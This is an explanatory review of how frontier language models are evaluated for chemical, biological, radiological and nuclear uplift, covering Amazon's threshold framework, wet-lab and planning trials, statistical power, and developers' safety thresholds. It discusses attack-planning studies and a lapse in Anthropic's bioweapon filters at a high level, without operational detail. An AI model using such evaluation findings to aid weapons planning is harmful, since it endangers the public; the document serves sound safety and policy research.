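Amazon promised in its safety framework to act if a model gave non-experts "material uplift", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out that it did not define "material". Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have since supplied a definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for who takes part in a study, which threats it covers and how much improvement counts as material.

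Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of training for non-experts. For chemistry and biology, a non-expert must have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, and can have at most an unfinished undergraduate major or minor, or equivalent experience. For nuclear scenarios there is no minimum, and the maximum is two courses in nuclear science. They exclude people below the minimum because those people could not act on a model's advice, and people above the maximum because they could plan an attack without it.

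The upper limit on participants' expertise is harder to defend. Many biology graduates could not plan an attack, and the argument about weapons is strongest for people with some training and one or two gaps in their knowledge. Gupta and colleagues also worry that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but random assignment would put experts in both groups and raise both scores. Their better reason is that most safety frameworks focus on novices, though a study with this limit does not measure uplift for experts.

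The threat must involve a weapon able to cause at least 100 casualties, and the plan must cover the steps from obtaining resources to carrying out the attack, except in the nuclear scenario, which covers only acquiring and moving material. Each participant receives a fixed target, budget and fictional attacker, so that plans within a field are comparable. Experts score the plans without knowing who used the model. Technical experts judge accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, while experts on terrorism and crime judge factors such as the chance of evading the police.

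Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, in which the model helps write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, in which it helps improve an existing one. They measure the two with three groups:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with search only | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans with search only | – |
| C | Plans with the model | – |

Generative uplift is the difference between group C's plans and the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the difference between group A's second-day and first-day plans. But group A also gets up to four more hours and a chance to think things over. Nobody revises a plan without the model, so the second comparison cannot separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of this extra time.

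Uplift is "material" if at least one measure improves, for both kinds of uplift, by a statistically significant amount that is at least 10 per cent of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a likelihood scale from 0 to 100. Because this threshold applies to the difference between scores, it can give a different impression from the ratio U. A rise in the estimated chance of success from 2 to 11 per cent is too small to be material, although U is 5.5. A rise from 40 to 70 per cent is large enough, although U is only 1.75.

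Requiring both kinds of uplift reduces false alarms and guards against errors caused by the lack of a comparison group. But an attacker needs only one kind, and a model that was excellent at writing plans but useless at revising them would not meet the criterion. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift could move in opposite directions, and under their combined rule only the radiological field showed material uplift.

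Three further criteria concern the quality of the model's help, and some are more useful than others. The first is a meaningful test, which requires at least 10 per cent of the plans made with the model to earn an expert-level rating for its instruction. The second requires more than 70 per cent of the plans to involve at least one instructional conversation. The researchers identify these conversations by looking in the model's answers for a word such as "steps" together with a technical word such as "gram", so a harmless recipe would also count. The third, for reliability, compares the experts' estimates with the record of real plots. For example, somebody used an agent in 23 of 89 known biological plots, so the average estimated chance of delivery must reach 26 per cent. This criterion doesn't measure uplift, because plans written with a search engine might also reach that level.

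### When a study finds nothing

A result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time when the model had no effect. A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when the model has an effect of a given size. Small trials often have very little power.

If the earlier scores of 0.05 and 0.20 are the shares of people who succeed, a trial with ten people in each group would typically produce no successes in one group and two in the other. Chance could easily produce that difference. A standard exact test would need about five successes against none to show a statistically significant difference, so it would miss this real fourfold improvement about 98 per cent of the time.

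Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a power of at least 95 per cent for the smallest effect that matters, which in this example would take about 125 people in each group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. Scoring participants on a finer scale than pass or fail increases power, but not enough to make up for having only eight or ten people in a group. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic trial in which participants scored 1.7 times as high with one model. The difference was not significant, but that is poor evidence that the model made no difference.

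Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend a much stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. With 125 people in each group, this would raise the chance of missing the fourfold improvement from 5 to about 20 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. They have the better argument when the concern is help with mass-casualty weapons, although false alarms also do harm if legitimate researchers lose a useful tool.

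The same disagreement affects the Amazon framework. A study that tests many measures will find some differences by chance. Gupta and colleagues correct for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a level of 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks, and want researchers to report the uncorrected results as well. With only 35 to 49 people in each group within a field, a finding of no material uplift is weaker evidence than a finding of material uplift.

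Researchers can support a claim of safety with an equivalence test. They state in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 10 points and the measured difference is 2. If the 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −12 to 16 points, the data do not rule out an uplift above the limit. If it runs from −3 to 7, there is good evidence that any uplift is below the limit. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test.

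Some researchers prefer to collect more data from each participant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a good study should take measurements at several points in a laboratory procedure and observe how people use the model. These data might show that novices with a model recover from mistakes that stop those without one, and so suggest which kinds of help to restrict. They cannot show how often this would happen in a larger population, so such a study complements a large trial but does not replace it.

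### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

Even a large trial can measure the wrong thing. Researchers cannot have participants carry out the real task, so they use safe proxy tasks that seem to need similar skills. In the Amazon study, the proxy was a written plan that nobody carried out, and the chance of success was an expert's estimate. A proxy also covers only some of the routes an attacker might take. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

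Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a proxy task is reliable. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking, fields of knowledge and resources it requires and the kind of risk it poses. A formula then scores how similar two tasks are. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to see whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other, and how similar the tasks must be for this to work. They could then estimate how far to trust a safe proxy for a dangerous task that they can describe but not run.

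The proposal is still a sketch. In a worked example, a similarity of 0.78 between two tasks gives an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid, but the constants are assumed, and they would give a 68 per cent chance even at a similarity of zero. The standard for validity is also low. The appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift, while the main text suggests 25 per cent. A more serious problem is that researchers can test only the pairs of tasks they can safely run, so applying the relation to weapons assumes that it also holds for tasks outside that set.

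A proxy task may still support a conclusion in one direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends that evaluators state before a test which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability. A model that fails a task clearly easier than the real one probably lacks the ability, but success on the easier task is much weaker evidence that it has the ability. The same logic applies to people working with a model, provided researchers have good reason to think one task is easier than the other.

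### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

A trial with hundreds of people takes months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Nor can researchers rerun it as they would a benchmark, because each new model needs new participants. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to estimate uplift from benchmark scores with a regression, a formula fitted to past results:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

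Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the trials already done. Biology and cybersecurity would have separate formulas, since different tests may predict uplift in each. A developer could put a new model's scores into the formula and run a human trial only as a spot check, or if the forecast exceeded a set limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses benchmarks as its main evidence, because uplift studies require so many resources. It selects only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, since a test that every model passes can't measure further improvement.

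There is little data for fitting such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies contains nine uplift ratios, from trials with different tasks and participants. If the formula used three or four benchmarks, many sets of weights would fit those nine ratios almost equally well but give different forecasts for the next model.

More trials would help with that, but the relation between test scores and uplift may change from one generation of models to the next. Suppose that among chatbots, U rose by 0.2 for each extra 10 points on a biology test. A later model might gain the same 10 points and also be able to watch a video of an experiment or work on a problem for hours as an agent. Its uplift could then rise by much more than 0.2. Users change as well, since people who have practised with AI for a year get more out of the same model. If developers ran new trials only on models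 with high forecasts, they could miss models whose uplift the old formula underestimates, so they would also need to test some models with low forecasts.

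## Evidence from uplift studies in biology and chemistry

Most uplift trials in biology and chemistry test written work, such as answers to questions, experimental protocols or attack plans, and very few test work in a wet lab. Recent models have greatly improved some kinds of written work, but the largest wet-lab trial found no clear improvement in finished experiments.

### Early planning studies

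The 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies both tested written planning and found no statistically significant effect. RAND's 45 participants worked in 15 teams, so the study had only 15 plans to compare. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Experts scored their answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy more for the biologists (0.88 points) than for the students (0.25 points), but both gains could easily be due to chance.

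Developers ran few such trials in the following year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies but listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

### Novices answering questions

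*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of difficult in silico (computer-based) biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

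Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. That is still a large effect, although the novices with models got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

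On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them. Expert virologists without models scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3 against 31.0 per cent), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3 against 32.5 per cent). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so these comparisons probably favour the novices.

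Novices showed no benefit from models in one long virology exercise, scoring 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. Both groups had received the scientific paper describing the method they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, so it is weak evidence either way.

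The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8 per cent and the best model 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the interaction between person and model. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from the test posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

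### Novices planning attacks

In Amazon's study, 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and were assessed on their plans rather than on answers to questions. The unreleased Amazon model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks.

| Field | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
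| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the lowest average estimate from any expert panel for plans made with the model. Experts rated the instruction almost equally highly in the chemical and radiological fields, but material uplift appeared in only one of them, so good instruction did not reliably lead to much better plans. In the chemical field, the model helped people revise practical parts of their plans, such as avoiding the police, but did not improve the science.

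The biological result looks very different from Zhang and colleagues', although both studies tested written work by people with little training. A novice can copy the right answer to a test question from the model, but a plan has many parts that must fit together, and a good answer about one part may not help if another is unworkable. The studies also used different models, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

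The trial tested the model before its safeguards were complete. Amazon then trained it further and updated its content filters to address the radiological problem. Gupta and colleagues report that no result exceeded the study's limits in a second round of testing.

### Trained scientists writing protocols

Anthropic has tested people with much more training and reports the results in its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and safety. For the Claude Mythos Preview card (April 2026), Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biological defence to write a complete protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody carried out the protocols, but graders checked each one for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

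The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better than the Opus 4.6 group because it could spread the same 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, but a difference of this size between groups of ten may also be chance.

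Every protocol had critical failures, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Mythos Preview, working as an agent without a biologist, averaged 4.0 failures over five runs. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, people working with the model did not clearly do better than the model alone, although here they had doctorates in biology.

Anthropic also gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and asked them to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The card does not describe a comparison group for this trial, so the trial is better evidence of the plans' quality than of uplift.

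For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic ran a trial on new chemical agents with ten PhD chemists. Seven used the model and three had only the internet. The system card describes the uplift as significant but gives no scores for the two groups, and three people are too few to show how much unaided chemists vary. The resulting plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and larger-scale production, problems the model could not solve. In a separate biology trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, and all five plans had critical gaps.

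In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher than all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

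If the model had made all six teams equally good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore better evidence that specialists lost their usual advantage than that generalists became superior. A repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) fits this interpretation. Anthropic reports that two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist ones, but graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. Neither exercise included teams without a model, so the specialists' usual advantage on this task is an assumption. Seven of nine participants in the repeat said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

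### Novices in a wet lab

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten of its employees, none with wet-lab experience, tried to make bacteria take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the group with o1 completed the experiment. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the o1 group. Even the first difference is weak evidence, since a difference at least this large in favour of the o1 group would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The supervising scientists also helped people who got stuck, which may have made the groups' results more alike.

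A far larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

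Three core tasks in the trial stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a gene-therapy virus that cannot copy itself. The trial also included a warm-up task and a measurement task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

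| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Five people with the internet alone did so, compared with four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a more than twofold increase.

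The often-quoted 1.42-fold uplift comes from a different analysis, which Hong and colleagues did not plan in advance. They combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate the effect on a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval for this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the same method gives a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

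Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons.

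A few able people account for much of the success at the core tasks. In the internet group, about 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. Five people did both, whereas only one or two would have if the two abilities were unrelated. They are also the kind of novices most likely to succeed at anything dangerous.

### Why written help may not lead to finished experiments

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single language model. In an early version of the Los Alamos pilot, a model with vision and voice often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

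Tacit knowledge does not explain the pattern across tasks. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet it was the core task on which novices did best and the models seemed to help most. The models did not help with assembling DNA, which involves a lot of work on paper, including reading sequences and choosing fragments. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be right.

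Novices often cannot spot mistakes that an expert might have noticed, and a model's fluent answer may make them more confident. Zhang and colleagues found that when novices using a model said they were 100 per cent sure of an answer, fewer than half of those answers were correct. Novices without models did even worse, at about 35 per cent. Anthropic's testers noticed a similar problem with a much newer model, Mythos 5.1. According to its card, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

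A mistake also does more damage in an experiment than on a test. Someone who gets one question in ten wrong still scores 90 per cent, but an experiment with ten essential steps and a 90 per cent chance of success at each will work only 35 per cent of the time. This explains the low success rates in both groups, but not why the model made so little difference. If help from a model raised the chance of success at every step from 80 to 90 per cent, the overall success rate would rise from 11 to 35 per cent. The absence of a clear improvement suggests that some difficult steps hardly improved. The results for assembling DNA fit this, because the group with models was ahead at every step except the last.

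Most benchmarks also don't test whether a person can ask good questions, because the expert who writes a test question has already decided which details matter. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know that the cloudiness is the problem, or that a photograph would help. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Despite four hours of training in using the models, participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

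### Two readings of the wet-lab trial

Many people take the trial as evidence that laboratory skill remains the main barrier for novices. If they are right, a repeat with better models should again show novices progressing faster through the early steps, but few completing the full sequence of steps. Extra practice, or video guidance and automated equipment, should help novices more than a model with more knowledge of biology. Trained technicians, who already have the manual skill, should gain more from the better models than novices.

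The other reading is that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect and that its models are obsolete. On this view, a larger trial of the same models would find a modest benefit, and trials of newer models would find larger ones, especially in assembling DNA, where the model's errors caused much of the poor performance. People with more experience using AI should also benefit more.

The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on the core tasks of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If the true effect on the core tasks is the estimated 1.32-fold increase, a trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group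 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A better repeat would therefore also use finer measures, such as the steps each person completes.

A small trial can still rule out a very large effect. A model that enabled most novices to finish the sequence would have produced dozens of successes instead of four. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result, which surprised most of them. The median forecast was 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent respectively.

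After learning the result, the forecasters expected the success rate with models to reach only 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. These forecasts are closer to the first reading, but the same people had just misjudged the trial, and AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected.

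Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, which is some evidence against the idea that people used the models too little. But the interval for this effect is wide (an odds ratio from 0.71 to 2.73), and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The age of the models is a stronger reason for caution. Anthropic's results for 2026 show better written protocols and generalists who can roughly match specialists, but also arithmetic errors, overconfident plans and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Failures of this kind hurt novices in 2025, and only another wet-lab trial can establish whether they have become rare enough to change the result.

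As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on a similar scale. In an article published by the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's authors explains some of the difficulty of repeating it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while participants were still in the laboratory. The author recommends running a new trial about every six months.

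### Who would reach a dangerous level first?

All the wet-lab participants were novices. No published trial appears to have compared trained scientists working in a laboratory with and without a model. This is a serious gap because there is a good argument that experts would reach a dangerous level first. They start closer to it, ask more precise questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. By the time an untrained person could complete the whole process with a model's help, people with partial training might have been able to do so for some time, in which case a trial with novices would reveal the danger late.

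Past attacks are also a reason to consider experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people given the means, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have an average of 0.2. The novices would then pose as large a total risk as the biologists even if each had only 1/1,500 of a biologist's chance of success. This calculation assumes that both groups are equally willing to try, which Righetti's estimates of bioterrorism risk do not. It also assumes that novices have a small but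 real chance of success, when for most of them the chance may be effectively zero.

The two arguments are compatible. Experts may reach a dangerous level first, and novices may contribute more to the total risk later if models become good enough to guide them through the whole process. In the near term, people with intermediate skill may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

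The evidence is mixed on whether models help experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, though not significantly. Testers of Mythos 5 found that it gave more help on scientific tasks to users with more expertise. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least. One of them cautioned that people may overrate a model outside their own field because they can't see its errors there. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped, but no participant had much, so the result is little evidence about graduates or professionals.

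Testing experts in a wet lab would be harder than testing novices. The METR article notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success in original research is difficult to define, and that dual-use work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so two small groups could easily be unequal from the start. Researchers could address this by having each scientist do two different but equally difficult harmless lab tasks, one with a model and one without, in varying order. Comparing each person's two results would remove much of the variation between people. The researchers would still have to find two suitable tasks and enough scientists willing to spend weeks on them.

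## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial of it. The leading companies therefore publish safety frameworks, which state in advance the capability thresholds, or levels of ability in a dangerous field, that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI soon followed. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

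When it published the third version of its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Fixing the condition before testing gives engineers time to build those safeguards and makes it harder for the company to justify not introducing them. A company with a finished model, waiting customers and a competitor about to launch will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. It has less room to do so if it has already said which results would require stricter safeguards, which is also why researchers choose the main measure of a trial in advance.

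### Three companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives the current wording of Anthropic's two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one critical capability level for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level.

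| Level | Who gets the help | Weapon | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create it |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | New and highly dangerous (for the expert); regulated or new (for the model alone) | Enables the expert to develop it, or completes the whole process |
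| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known, with potential for catastrophic damage | Significant help to make or obtain it and use it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New, with potential for catastrophic harm | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to use |
| Google DeepMind tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Known or new | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
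| Google DeepMind critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Known or new | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their lower levels by the attacker's training, whereas Google DeepMind uses the attacker's resources. A rich cult with no biologists could count as a group of novices under OpenAI's definition but might have too much money to meet Google DeepMind's. The difference matters more for a trained virologist with a small budget who wants to make a known pathogen. This person is too skilled for OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1, and the weapon is not new enough for Anthropic's CB-2 or the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns experts. A model that helped only such people could stay below all four of these thresholds, even though people with intermediate skill may matter most in the near term. Google DeepMind's levels would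 cover them.

OpenAI and Anthropic separate known weapons from new ones because a new agent could do far more damage. OpenAI says capabilities at its Critical level could lead to millions of deaths. Google DeepMind instead uses expected harm, which combines the chance of an attack with its consequences, so a small increase in a large danger could count as much as a large increase in a smaller one. The company therefore has to estimate harm in particular scenarios. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called such estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. The same lack of data led to very wide ranges in Righetti's model of bioterrorism.

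The definitions also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High level is about creating a threat, but CB-1 also requires help with using it. A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin but not spreading it might therefore meet only OpenAI's threshold.

Two of the companies specify a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, so small improvements across successive models are counted together. But when Google DeepMind later decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, it may also use a current baseline by considering whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protections.

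The frameworks also differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and its framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at the critical level. A simpler assessment is enough at the tracked level.

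### Met, ruled out, or treated as met

A company may conclude from its tests that a model meets a threshold, as Amazon in effect did when its trial found material uplift for radiological attacks. To rule out the threshold, the company needs positive evidence that the model lacks the ability, such as failure on tasks clearly easier than the real one. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the company can treat the model as if it meets the threshold.

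Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards, including classifiers, at the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 for a model able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic training. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at a lower level.

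Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" about the risk its models pose in biology. The models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. A long wet-lab trial that the company supported did not settle the question.

The Mythos 5.1 card has an example of this ambiguity. Developers often set indicative thresholds, which are scores on single evaluations that they treat as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic had set one at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. From these results and its other evidence, the company concluded only that the model's abilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". The card's executive summary is less careful and states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, so someone who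 reads only the summary could mistake a precautionary judgment for a finding.

Precaution can be sensible even when a company doubts that its model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 50p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Safeguards are then the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

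A company that followed this rule would restrict many harmless models, so outsiders could not infer from a restriction that the company thought the model was probably dangerous. Anthropic ran into this problem. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but it now says its own uncertainty makes for "a weak external case".

Precaution also depends on the safeguards running, and for eleven months Anthropic did not fully carry out its cautious decision about Opus 4. From May 2025 until April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not operate on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened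 out even the kind of attacker CB-1 describes. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts for harmful biology. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still revised its published estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

### How Anthropic changed CB-2

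Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new definition of the threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since its February report. The old definition covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as The Next Web explains, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but does not consider that enough to meet the new threshold.

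There is a reasonable case for the new wording. A model that saves a weapons specialist a month of reading has helped significantly, but the specialist would have finished the work without it. If the barrier to new weapons is a shortage of specialists, the risk rises most when a team no longer needs one. Whether a model can replace a specialist is also somewhat easier to test than whether it helps one, since evaluators can check whether a team with the model performs as well as a team with a specialist.

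Substituting for a specialist is only one way a model can increase the danger. A hostile programme that already employs a specialist might use the model to try three times as many designs, which would raise its chance of success without replacing anyone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

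Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that he doesn't expect companies to treat their thresholds as binding commitments. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks their decisions so far have mostly been good, but he wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing should not count, because people in a hurry to release a product will find rationalisations.

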